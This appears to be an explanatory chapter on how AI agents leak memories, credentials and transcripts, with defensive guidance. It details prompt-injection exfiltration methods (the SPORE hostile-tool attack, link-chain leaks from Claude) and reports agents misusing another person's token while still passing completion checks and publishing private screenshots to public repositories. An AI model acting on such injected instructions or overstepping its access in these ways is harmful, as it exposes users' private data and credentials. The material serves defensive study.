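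Credentials can cause more direct harm. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines assistants that keep several people's credentials in one memory. An agent usually misused a credential when the memory held only one for the app, and it belonged to someone else but was worded as if it were the user's. Misuse nearly disappeared when the memory also held the user's own credential. In 29 runs, the agent used another person's token and still passed the official check for completing the task, so a company that measured only task completion would have missed the misuse.

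Software faults can also open a store that the developers meant to divide:

- *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes memory software that extracted facts from conversations but dropped the owner's label. The program treated unlabelled facts as common property, so every agent could read that Alice was meeting Mallory at three. The developers found the fault before any outside user was exposed and fixed it with one line of code.
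- *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that sorts a customer's agents into fleets and gives each agent a trust level. An agent at level 1 could fetch another fleet's record, which the rules reserved for level 2, because the code checked only which customer the record belonged to. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, covers Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. Its chat memory had a default conversation identifier that could expose one user's data to another if the developer did not replace it.

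The remedy is to enforce ownership on every search. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

R(q, π) ⊆ {m : π ∈ scope(m)}.

Every record that a search returns for a user must list that user among its permitted readers. In MemLeak, a study with synthetic users, any one of three changes was enough to block leaks between users: splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owned the results before the model received them. A summary made from several people's records needs its own check, since its readers may be entitled to see only some of the sources.

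### When a private memory meets a hostile tool

Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0, a memory service for developers, all tie each user's memories to that user's account. An attacker with an ordinary account can therefore retrieve only their own records. The researchers tested whether a tool's operator could bypass this restriction.

The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and changes what its server returns after people have connected it to their agents. When a user asks about the weather, the agent calls the tool and receives hostile text. The harness uses that text to search the user's memory and passes the results to the model. The hostile instructions then lead the model to include those results in another call to the attacker's tool. Separating users' memory stores doesn't stop the attack, because the store is giving a user's records to that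 user's own agent. If the tool requires people to sign in, the attacker may also learn whose memories they are.

Gao and colleagues' method is called SPORE. Earlier methods put the topic phrase and the command in the same text. The command distorts the text's embedding, so searches on different topics keep returning the same records. SPORE sends the topic phrase and the command at different times and relies on the session history to keep the command available to the model. It can also leave behind text that restarts the extraction later.

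The test agent used GPT-5-mini and held either 200 records from conversations between patients and doctors or 200 from personal conversations. The extraction rate is the share of those records that reached the attacker's tool.

| Scenario | Requests that call the hostile tool | Medical records | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent triggering | 200 | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| The user continues in the same session | 1 | 14.0% | 5.0% |
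| The user continues in the same session | 5 | 25.0% | 22.0% |
| The user continues in the same session | 20 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| The user opens new sessions | 1 | 76.5% | 69.0% |

One trigger followed by new sessions yielded more than 20 triggers did in continuing sessions because the agent had written the attacker's text into long-term memory, where it does not expire. The simulated user then asked 200 routine questions close in meaning to that text, so the harness kept retrieving it. In the continuing sessions, the attacker's text dropped out of the recent history after a few requests failed to revive it. When the new-session questions were less similar to the text, the rate for medical records fell to 42.0 per cent. The 76.5 per cent rate therefore applies to a user with a regular habit that the attacker guessed correctly.

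Victims might also notice the agent failing. It properly answered 61.5 per cent of requests about the medical data when triggering was frequent, and 67.5 per cent in the new-session test. Failures this common would annoy people, although few would guess that a weather service was copying the agent's memory.

With frequent triggering, the extraction rate rose from about 60 per cent when the harness retrieved two records per search to 90.5 per cent when it retrieved six. Retrieving more memories can help the model answer ordinary questions, but it also lets an attacker extract more per call.

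Results were lower on two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, which Gao and colleagues filled with test data and connected to Mem0. Dify leaked 53.0 per cent with frequent triggering, 46.5 per cent in continuing sessions and 34.0 per cent across new sessions. Coze leaked 60.5, 67.5 and 29.5 per cent under the same conditions. Only three of these six configurations exceeded 50 per cent, although Gao and colleagues write that most did. The tests still show that the attack works on software whose internals the attacker can't see.

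GPT-5-mini is now an old model, but newer models have the same problem. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack that reaches an agent's memory through social interaction. The paper tested it on six recent models connected to a memory system called Hindsight. The attack exposed private data in 50.0 per cent of attempts on GPT-5.6-Luna, the lowest rate, and 74.0 per cent on Qwen3.8-Max, the highest. These are success rates per attempt, so they can't be compared with the shares of records in the table.

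### Leaks from commercial assistants

In July 2026, Ayush Paul, a developer, got Claude's chat assistant to send details from its memory to a website he controlled. He used the ordinary product with no experimental settings. The site's log shows his name, employer and home town, and Paul says the assistant also sent answers to his security questions. The conversation showed no sign of this.

Anthropic had anticipated that a hostile page might tell Claude to put a secret in a web address and open it. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Claude's tool for opening web pages could visit only addresses the user had typed, addresses its search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already opened. An attacker's site could still lead the model through a chain of links on the site, and the links the model chose spelled out the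 secret.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it opens. The company said it had already found the flaw internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. The fix works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, but it makes the tool less convenient. Someone who wants Claude to read the next page of an online manual may now have to paste in its address or hope the search tool finds it.

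Researchers have since reported similar flaws in two other assistants. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft's Copilot. The attack combined malicious web addresses with false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Microsoft patched the flaws on its own servers. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had used pop-up windows in web pages to get past Lockdown Mode, a restrictive security setting, and reach a user's entire ChatGPT history. OpenAI patched that flaw too. Each patch closed a particular route, but the agents still hold private memories and read text from strangers, so a new route could expose those memories again.

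### Agents that pass data to one another

Suppose the reporting agent hands the fifty customer rows to a second agent that writes emails to customers. An outsider who replies to one of those emails may be able to get the rows from the second agent without ever contacting the reporting agent.

*AgentLeak* (2026) identifies seven channels through which data can leak in a multi-agent system. Five of them, such as the arguments of calls to outside services, cross the system's boundary, and companies can apply ordinary security controls to them. The other two are internal channels, the messages between agents and the agents' stored memory. The messages often contain the whole context of a task, including details that a filter would remove from a reply to the user. The frameworks that *AgentLeak* examined had no comparable protection for either internal channel.

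In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues tested how memory leakage depends on which agents can talk to each other. They put synthetic personal details into one agent's memory, removed them from the task instructions, and had another agent try to draw them out over several rounds of conversation. They describe the pattern of connections as fundamental to how much leaks. A company therefore has to test the arrangement it uses, and test it again after connecting a new agent.

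Attacks can expose how a group of agents is set up, as well as personal data. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes MASLEAK, an attack that recovers the agents' standing instructions and a map of which agents communicate. An attacker could use those details to choose which agent to approach next.

### Defences and what they cost

Gao and colleagues tested two defences against SPORE with frequent triggering. Adding rules to the agent's standing instructions that forbade sending private data cut extraction from 80.0 to 32.5 per cent. Having another language model screen each tool response for hidden instructions instead cut it to 54.0 per cent. Both defences worked better against RAG-Thief, whose extraction rate fell from 30.0 to 1.5 per cent with the added rules and to 10.0 per cent with the screening. MEXTRA's rate stayed at 3.0 per cent with either defence. Gao and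 colleagues attribute SPORE's remaining extraction to its wording, which software had optimised to get past rules written in ordinary language.

They did not measure how either defence affected the agent's normal work. The screening model adds a call for every tool response and will presumably reject some harmless responses. Rules against sending private data could also stop an agent from telling a restaurant about the user's allergies, which is a useful function of memory. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation called HEAMS in which a policy limiting what the agent recalled reduced both leaks and the sharing of permitted information. Shorter memories also leak less, with a similar trade-off.

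*MemPot* detects extraction instead of trying to prevent each leak. It adds decoy records to the memory, worded so that an attacker's questions are likely to retrieve them and ordinary questions are not. The system then decides whether a user is an attacker with a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the odds after every question. Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker's question retrieves a decoy and p₀ the chance that an ordinary user's does. The running ratio is

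Λ = (p₁ / p₀)^h × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^(n − h),

where n is the number of questions so far and h is the number that retrieved a decoy. The system raises an alarm when Λ passes an upper limit and clears the user when it falls below a lower one.

In an invented example, a question draws out a decoy with probability 0.6 if it comes from an attacker (p₁) and 0.02 if it comes from an ordinary user (p₀). Each question that draws out a decoy multiplies the likelihood ratio by 30, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by about 0.41. Two decoys in a row bring the ratio to 900, well past 95, the usual limit for a designer who accepts 1 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent missed attackers. The test works better against an attacker who sends many questions, because one who wants only a single password might get it with the first question and leave.

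Gao and colleagues recommend limiting what each tool can receive. The platform would classify memories by sensitivity and might give a weather service only the user's home town. Because ordinary software would enforce the limit, no wording in a tool's response could lift it. The researchers did not build or test this design, and somebody would have to classify the memories correctly and decide what each tool needs.

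### What a refusal shows

Suppose the manager's company asks its reporting agent for the database password and the agent refuses. The password may still be in the agent's memory. The memory search may have returned other records, so the model never saw the password, or it may have returned the password and the model declined to repeat it. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to log which records entered the context window. A different question or a model update could also change the result. To establish that the password is gone, somebody has to search the memory store and everything derived from it. Checking whether a deleted memory can return requires a separate test.

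Asking more questions gives better evidence, but only about questions of the same kind. If a tester plants 50 canaries and recovers none, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent. Lin and colleagues similarly note that, in deletion tests, a finite set of probes estimates the risk only for the probes and access the tester chose.

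The choice of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. *Is it my preference?* compared its new attack with three others. Two of the three extracted nothing from GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, while the new attack succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts on Luna and 56.8 per cent on Terra. A vendor that had tested with only those two attacks would have found no leaks in either model.

A canary test should record the arguments of every tool call and every address the agent opens. A test that searched only the agent's replies would have missed Paul's attack, because the secret left through the choice of links and never appeared in the conversation. The test should also check for secrets that leave in pieces.

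A positive result is easier to interpret. If a random canary turns up at an outside server, it must have come from the agent or from someone else who had it. An ordinary personal detail is weaker evidence, since a model can guess or invent one.

The company can't learn from any of these tests whether the stranger got the password from the agent two months ago, because the agent's memory, tools and model may all have changed since then. To find out, the investigator has to go back to the transcripts.

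## Tracing transcripts and credentials that have already leaked

The stranger could have read the database password in a leaked copy of the transcript, even if the reporting agent never passed it to them. Since the start of 2025, agent records and chats have leaked through a supplier, accidental publication, a database that needed no password, and links people created to share a conversation. An investigator has to check all four routes, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

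### The theft of Cursor's traces

In autumn 2026 an attacker used a stolen archive of agent traces to break into Cursor, the company that makes the code editor. Cursor described the attack in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

Cursor gave Fireworks AI, a supplier that trains and runs models, an access key to a read-only storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. The traces came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, and Cursor was allowed to train models on them.

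A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor used, and from there reached archived source code, some customer support messages, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor does not explain how keys to its own services got into the traces. The simplest explanation is that some of the sessions belonged to its own staff.

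On 29 October the attacker used a credential from the stolen internal data to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. The exposure lasted from about 2.27 am to 1.35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours, according to Cursor's first notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The extension collected information about the machine and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, which would let an outsider connect back into it, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day, and Cursor does not say how many ran the extension.

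Cursor had already detected the intruder through its monitoring and begun cutting off access. It last saw the intruder on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

Cursor says the attacker obtained traces from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users, all of them outside Privacy Mode, and API credentials belonging to less than 0.01 per cent of customers. The company published no totals, so outsiders can't work out how many users or customers were affected. The two percentages also have different bases, since one customer may be a firm with thousands of users.

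Privacy Mode kept users' sessions out of the stolen archive but did not protect users who downloaded the malicious extension. Some of the people at risk on 29 October had therefore never had a trace that Fireworks could access.

This account comes only from Cursor, which benefits from starting with a supplier's mistake and reporting small percentages. But Cursor also concedes that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It told affected customers which of their keys had leaked, so they can check part of the account themselves.

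### Why a few missed credentials were enough

A percentage per user tells each user how likely it is that the leak affected them. The risk to the company depends on whether the archive contains even one credential that opens something important. If each trace contains a working credential with probability p, and the archive holds N traces, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

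Suppose one trace in 100 originally contained a credential, and a filter removed 99 per cent of them. One trace in 10,000 would still contain one. The chance of finding at least one would be about 1 per cent in a sample of 100 traces and 63 per cent in a sample of 10,000. A sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain at least one, and about ten on average.

The formula assumes that the traces are independent, but they are not quite. One person's sessions tend to repeat the same key, so ten traces might yield only two or three different credentials. But an attacker needs only one that works, and software can search the archive in minutes. A company that shares a year of traces with a supplier should expect the archive to contain live credentials, even with a good filter.

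Apiiro, a software security company, found a similar effect of size in the files where Claude Code saves users' approvals. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. The files grow as people approve more commands.

### Passwords saved with approved commands

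In the leak that Apiiro measured in early November 2026, developers had published the secrets themselves. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the rule can be either a pattern that covers many commands or one exact command. If the exact command includes a password, the program saves the password in plain text. If the developer then publishes the project on GitHub with that file included, anyone can read the password.

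If the sales manager had used Claude Code and given that answer when the agent asked to query the database, the password could be in such a file, and deleting old transcripts would not remove it.

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories (project folders with their full history) from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file, of which 1,122 (about 1.1 per cent) contained secrets. It also searched older versions of the file, a related settings file that teams share, and agent transcripts stored in repositories. In all, it counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The breakdown below combines figures from IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

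| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Number |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the file that stores approvals | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file, still in the repository's history | 734 |
| Shared settings files and transcripts together | 426, by subtraction |

The file that stores approvals therefore accounts for about 83 per cent of the total. Transcripts account for at most 426 secrets and probably far fewer, since 298 of the shared settings files also contained at least one secret. This doesn't show that transcripts contain fewer secrets, because coding agents usually keep them outside the project folder. A developer has to copy or export a transcript before it can end up on GitHub, as the AgentLogs dataset shows some do.

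Apiiro did not try any of the 2,539 secrets, so nobody knows how many still worked. To be counted, a value had to match a known key format or be a password or token next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer also had to agree. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was live. Some of the others may have expired or come from test systems. But the count leaves out passwords for servers on private networks, such as a company database that accepts only internal connections.

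The secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers. One file held the owner password of a medical-records database. The owners included 63 organisations. Half of the affected repositories had contained the secret for at least 217 days.

Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about how the files became public. In a reply reprinted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, said the program automatically tells Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, to ignore the file, so people must have created and added these copies by hand. Apiiro objects that the instruction applies only to one user's settings on one computer. It also found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) listing Claude as co-author had altered the file. This is fairly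 strong evidence that Claude often commits the file itself, but it doesn't show whether the developer had asked it to include everything in the folder.

Users had already reported the problem in August 2025, but a bot closed the bug report for inactivity the following January. In April 2026 the security company Lakera published a count of the same file in npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Its post, *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys*, credits a LinkedIn post by Kirill Efimov with spotting the files first. Of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file and 33 of those files held credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is one file in 13, compared with about one in 93 in Apiiro's search. Different definitions of a credential could explain part of the gap, and people who publish packages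 may use the agent more heavily.

### Screenshots that agents published

Some agents have published internal material while doing what a developer asked. In September 2026 the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories, which developers at more than 300 organisations had exposed through their agents. Glow's *PixelLeak* traces the images to ordinary requests to fix a screen and attach before-and-after pictures for colleagues to review. GitHub's tool for attaching pictures works in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the pictures in a new public repository and linked to them.

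Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and Opus 5, using a toy Minesweeper game in a private repository. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not show reviewers images from a private repository, so it created a public one to hold them. The technical problem was real, but the agent did not consider who else could see the images.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of a billing screen that showed a utility company's records. The screenshots were in the developer's personal GitHub account and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week, and between them they published more than 1,000 pictures and screen recordings, including some of features that the vendor did not plan to release for weeks or months. About a third of the affected organisations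 had developers running an open-source tool that publishes review screenshots. In several large organisations, the agent had found the tool without help.

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, notes that Glow did not name the organisations, so readers have to take the count on trust. The mechanism is easy to check with the laboratory test. Glow expects there are more cases, so its figures are probably a minimum.

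A company that collects its agents' transcripts could search them for commands that create public repositories and find a leak before an outsider does. The manufacturer's security team had not noticed the leak, partly because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and posted to an account that the company did not control.

### An open database and shared links

On 29 January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz announced that it had found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, open to the internet without a password. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including readable chat history and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which soon closed it. Wiz counted log lines, so its figure does not show how many people or conversations the exposure affected. It also could not establish whether anyone else had copied the data first.

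A forum thread, *Exploring Offical Provider Options for DeepSeek Integration in Cursor*, describes the contents as customers' requests and OpenTelemetry records, the kind of data a company's monitoring dashboard collects. The user who posted the warning thought people were better off using DeepSeek's model through Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks, the supplier whose exposed key later gave access to Cursor's own archive.

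Users who create sharing links make a copy on purpose but may misjudge who can find it. ChatGPT lets people create a web address for a conversation, and in 2025 it offered a separate option that allowed search engines to list the page. At the end of July 2025, *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some of them about health and other private matters. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and said it was working to remove the pages from search results. In August, *404 Media* reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, and removing pages from search results could not delete those copies.

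These users shared ordinary chats, which they had at least seen. Sharing an agent session can be worse if the link includes tool output. If the manager sent a colleague such a link to show how the report was fixed, it could also expose the settings file and the fifty customer rows, which the manager had never opened.

### Who found the leaks, and who counted

| Route | Case | Who found it | Basis of the count | What the counter had to gain |
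|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier breach | Cursor's traces, 2026 | Cursor's own monitoring | Cursor's internal records | Keeping its customers' trust |
| Accidental publication | Saved approvals, 2026 | Apiiro, searching public code | Public GitHub files over three days | Customers for its security products |
| Accidental publication | PixelLeak, 2026 | Glow's researchers | Images in public repositories | Customers for its security products |
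| Open database | DeepSeek, 2025 | Wiz, examining DeepSeek's public systems | Log lines | Customers for its cloud security products |
| Sharing link | ChatGPT, 2025 | Journalists, using a search engine | Pages in search results | Readers |

The figures all have some value, even though security companies have a reason to report large numbers and Cursor had a reason to report small ones. Apiiro published its counting rule and admitted that it hadn't tested the secrets, and DeepSeek closed the database that Wiz described. But the counts are in different units (users, secrets, images, log lines and web pages), so they can't show which route leaks the most.

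The cases also over-represent data that anyone could reach. Outsiders found all of them except the Cursor theft, which was possible only because the data was public. When someone copies a private archive with a valid key, only the owner or the supplier can notice. If neither is watching, the theft may go undiscovered for months, until a stranger logs in somewhere with a password from the archive. The company in the running example is in that position, and it can't learn from the published counts how common its problem is.

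### Revoking the password and searching for copies

The company should change the database password before it knows how the stranger got it. Apiiro likewise advises replacing every credential the approvals file has ever held before cleaning up. Deleting the file from GitHub leaves earlier versions in the repository's history and doesn't affect other people's copies. Apiiro found 211 such copies, made from 74 repositories, that contained the same secrets.

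Owners often fail to revoke leaked credentials. In July 2026 Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding secrets, tested credentials from a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and found 543,699 that still worked. The median one had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009 (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). Agents did not cause most of these leaks, many of which are older than coding agents. But a leaked credential can keep working for years, so a password in a transcript from last year needs replacing as much as one from last week.

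Cursor replaced the exposed credentials it had found, starting with the riskiest, and then all the credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. It also temporarily shut down some services, which disrupted parts of the product. A small company would struggle to do all that for one password, but it can replace the reporting login, check what else that login could reach, and save the database's connection records before they expire.

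The next step is to search for copies. General-purpose scanners miss many secrets in agent records, because a password inside a command looks like an ordinary word. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57 per cent). Together they flagged 907 (81 per cent) and missed 215.

Unlike a scanner, the company knows the password and can search for that exact text. It shouldn't ask an agent to do the search, because the agent would store the password in a new transcript. Typing the password into a command line may also leave a copy in the command history. The search should cover the manager's transcripts and approvals file, any older versions of that file, the monitoring service, and the provider's stores that the company can still query.

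A search also has to cover repositories outside the company's own. In 93 per cent of the PixelLeak cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, so Glow advises starting the search with the people who work on the private code, including those who have left. Text scanners don't read pictures, so somebody has to look at the screenshots or run text recognition on them.

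A search can confirm that a leaked copy contained the password, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. If the company finds the password in a public file dated before the stranger's first login, that file is a plausible source. If the password is also in the traces the company sent to a monitoring service, those traces are a second plausible source, and only the access records for both could show which one the stranger used. Someone who downloaded the public file might not appear in any record the company can see.

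### Telling the people affected

Once the company knows which copies were exposed, it can work out whose data was in them. A hurried team might find the transcript by searching for the password, replace the password, and overlook the customers in the fifty rows. A stranger who had the whole transcript would also have those customers' names, email addresses and orders, which nobody can revoke.

Cursor's notifications are a useful model, at least as the company describes them. When a team's credentials had leaked, it emailed the team's administrators a list of the keys to replace. It also asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them, which protects customers who don't read the email. It separately contacted people whose support messages or business details the attacker might have seen. It told users outside Privacy Mode that if they had received no notice, their data was not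 in the stolen traces.

That last assurance depends on an accurate record of what was in the storage area when the attacker copied it. A company that deletes a leaked archive immediately may lose its only record of whom to notify. It would do better to close outside access, keep a sealed copy until it has identified everyone in it, and then delete that copy.

Outsiders who discover a leak have to decide when to publish, because publishing alerts organisations they missed but also helps attackers find the leaked data. Glow began contacting organisations on 9 September and published on 29 September, which gave them up to 20 days to remove the images.

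On 30 October Cursor told users who may have installed the malicious extension what signs of infection to look for and gave them scripts to check their machines. It later warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough. If the extension ran, the attacker may have read any agent transcripts on the machine. Those users therefore need to search their transcripts for credentials and replace any they find.

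## Keeping secrets out of the record

The company has changed its database password, but the reporting agent will write the new one into its next transcript unless the company also changes how the agent works. The surest remedy is never to give the agent the password. Where that isn't practical, the harness can leave content out of its records, remove secrets before it writes the records, or store a short summary instead of the full text. The company can also scan the stored files for secrets afterwards, but other copies may exist by then. Future investigators won't have whatever the company removes, even if they need it.

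### Holding the credential outside the agent

Agents usually see credentials because their tools need them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88 per cent required a credential and 53 per cent relied on a static key or token, which usually keeps working until somebody replaces it.

Such a key can reach the transcript by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. They searched the text and code, ran suspicious skills in an isolated sandbox with mock credentials, and found that 520 leaked credentials. Of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from debugging lines that print a value to the screen. When an agent runs such a script, the harness captures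 the printed text, including any key, as tool output and sends it to the model.

A credential broker prevents this by keeping the real key in a separate program. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can run its commands in a sandbox that would normally contain the user's API keys. With the broker that Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes, the sandbox contains meaningless placeholders instead. A request then goes through these steps:

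1. A script in the sandbox calls a model provider and sends the placeholder as its key.
2. The broker, which runs outside the sandbox, receives the connection and checks the destination against a list of allowed addresses.
3. If the destination isn't on the list, the broker rejects the request before any data leaves the machine.
4. Otherwise it decrypts the request, swaps the placeholder for the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.

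With a broker, a script that prints its key prints only a placeholder, which is useless to someone who reads the transcript elsewhere. This protection fails if someone redirects the traffic or steals the private key for the certificate that lets the broker decrypt it.

The broker is off by default and works only with Docker, one of several kinds of sandbox Hermes supports. Credentials for Amazon's and Google's clouds stay in the sandbox because those services require the program to sign each request or generate short-lived tokens, which the broker can't do by simply swapping credentials. The main Hermes program also still uses real keys for its own calls to the model.

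It wouldn't hide the reporting agent's password either, because it replaces keys in web requests, and a database login normally isn't one. The company could instead write a small service that logs in to the database, runs the report's query and returns the rows. This would keep the password out of the settings file and the transcript. The transcript would still contain the fifty customer rows. A hidden instruction in a web page could still lead the agent to request more rows, so the service should accept only the queries the report needs.

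Ganesan points out that a key kept in a vault or broker still works for anyone who steals it. Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware that never releases it. A person approves in advance what the agent may do with the key, and approves risky actions one by one. Ganesan hasn't built the full system and argues for its security only informally.

Brokers hardly hinder an investigator and may even help. The Hermes broker logs each connection, swap and rejected request outside the sandbox, so an agent confined there can't easily edit the log. Ganesan's design would sign and chain such records and send the latest fingerprint to the service with each request, so the service would have its own evidence of any later change. It would mark file edits and other local actions as reported by the harness, because they never pass through the key-holding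 program. An investigator still has to match the broker's log with the transcript, usually by time.

### Recording steps without their content

Monitoring software can record that a step happened without recording its text. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes such traces in Dynamo, the company's software for running models on many machines. By default, they record timings, token counts and which machine handled the request, but not prompts, responses or tool arguments. For the weekly report, a trace would show a few model calls and the size of each, so someone who stole it would not get the password or the customers' names.

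Even so, the traces can hold secrets. Dynamo also stores certain headers (labels that the customer's program attaches to a request) exactly as it receives them, and NVIDIA warns that they can contain arbitrary data. If a developer put an access token in one of those headers, Dynamo would record it in a trace that supposedly contains no content.

This choice limits an investigator the most. They could see that the reporting agent used the database at 10.14, but not which query it ran or whether an address in a later email came from a web page. A compromise is to leave out the text but record the name of each tool, the destination of each request and the links between records, which Yun and colleagues showed to matter. That would show whether the agent contacted an unfamiliar server, though not what it sent there.

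### Redaction by pattern

A company that needs to keep some of the text can use software to remove secrets before saving the record. Pattern-based redaction searches for strings in a known format. Many services begin their keys with fixed characters, so a rule can look for those characters followed by at least 20 letters or digits. Another rule looks for a word such as "password" followed by an equals sign and masks whatever comes next.

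Software that masks secrets needs a separate rule for each new format. According to a post on DEV Community, Hermes masked Google's access tokens only when they appeared next to a known field name, so a token on its own was left unmasked. The fix added two patterns with a minimum length, so that short harmless strings would not be masked. According to Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026), two Hermes builds in mid-November added or repaired rules for Discord tokens, passwords in the query part of a database address, passwords containing quotation marks, and login values in the settings of a JavaScript package manager. One of the builds also stopped the software from mistaking the names of system services for email addresses.

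For secrets that follow no known pattern, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A key made of 32 different characters scores 5 bits per character. Suppose an administrator chose the password "reporting7", which scores 3.12. A threshold of 3.5 would catch the key and miss the password. Lowering it to 3.0 would catch both, along with ordinary words such as "explanation", which scores 3.10. An administrator's made-up password looks too much like normal language for this test to separate them.

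In Apiiro's search of saved approvals, gitleaks and TruffleHog each missed roughly half of the files that contained secrets, and 19 per cent escaped both. About 21 per cent would have escaped both if the scanners' misses were unrelated, so running a second scanner helped roughly as much as one could hope. The true miss rates may be higher, because Apiiro could count only the files its own method had found, and it credited a scanner with a file even if the scanner found just one of several secrets there.

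Broad rules also match harmless text. Chen and colleagues first searched 17,022 skills for key prefixes and words such as "token" and "password". The search flagged 8,679 skills, but closer checks found that only 520 of the 17,022 leaked credentials. They meant the keyword list as a coarse first filter, but a redactor that masked every match would have removed a great deal of harmless text, including sentences telling users that they need an API key. They also found that 76.3 per cent of the leaks became visible only when they read the skill's description together with its code, which a rule that checks one line at a time can't do.

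### Redaction by model

A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, can judge from context which passages are private, and software can then replace them with labels. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Session Export* describes this kind of filter in fast-agent, a toolkit for building agents. When a user exports a session to share it, the filter runs on the user's machine and redacts the exported copy before the program saves or uploads it. The document calls the result a "data-minimisation aid, not anonymisation", and warns that the filter can miss private data and remove harmless text.

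A model can handle some secrets in ordinary sentences. Suppose the manager had typed, "the login is the same as last year's, but with a 7 at the end". The sentence contains no password and matches no pattern, but anyone who had last year's password could work out the new one. A model might recognise the problem, but it would have to delete the whole sentence to fix it. It might just as easily let the sentence through, since nothing in it looks like a credential.

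A miss rate measured on other people's text is a poor guide to a company's own sessions, but the company can measure its own rate by planting canaries of several kinds. In a hypothetical test with 50 of each kind, a filter might catch all the keys with known prefixes, 30 of the made-up passwords and 5 of the passwords described in sentences. It would have missed 43 per cent overall, but a company whose databases all use made-up passwords should expect it to miss 40 per cent, and a company that uses only keys with known prefixes should expect a miss rate close to zero.

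Redaction leaves an investigator less certain about what happened. If the filter has replaced the password with a label, the investigator can see that the settings file contained a credential, but not whether it was the one the stranger used. Removing harmless text by mistake can be worse, since the missing words may be the address the agent sent the data to. A log of what the filter removed, by type and position, would at least let the investigator tell gaps the filter made from gaps that were already there.

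### Screenshots and forgotten files

Text filters can't read pictures, so redacting a secret in a screenshot requires software that recognises the text and blacks out the right part of the image. If the software misreads a single character in the secret's prefix, the filter's pattern won't match. Agents that work in a browser can often avoid this problem by reading the page's text instead of taking a screenshot, but that text also needs redacting, and investigators lose the best evidence of what was on the screen.

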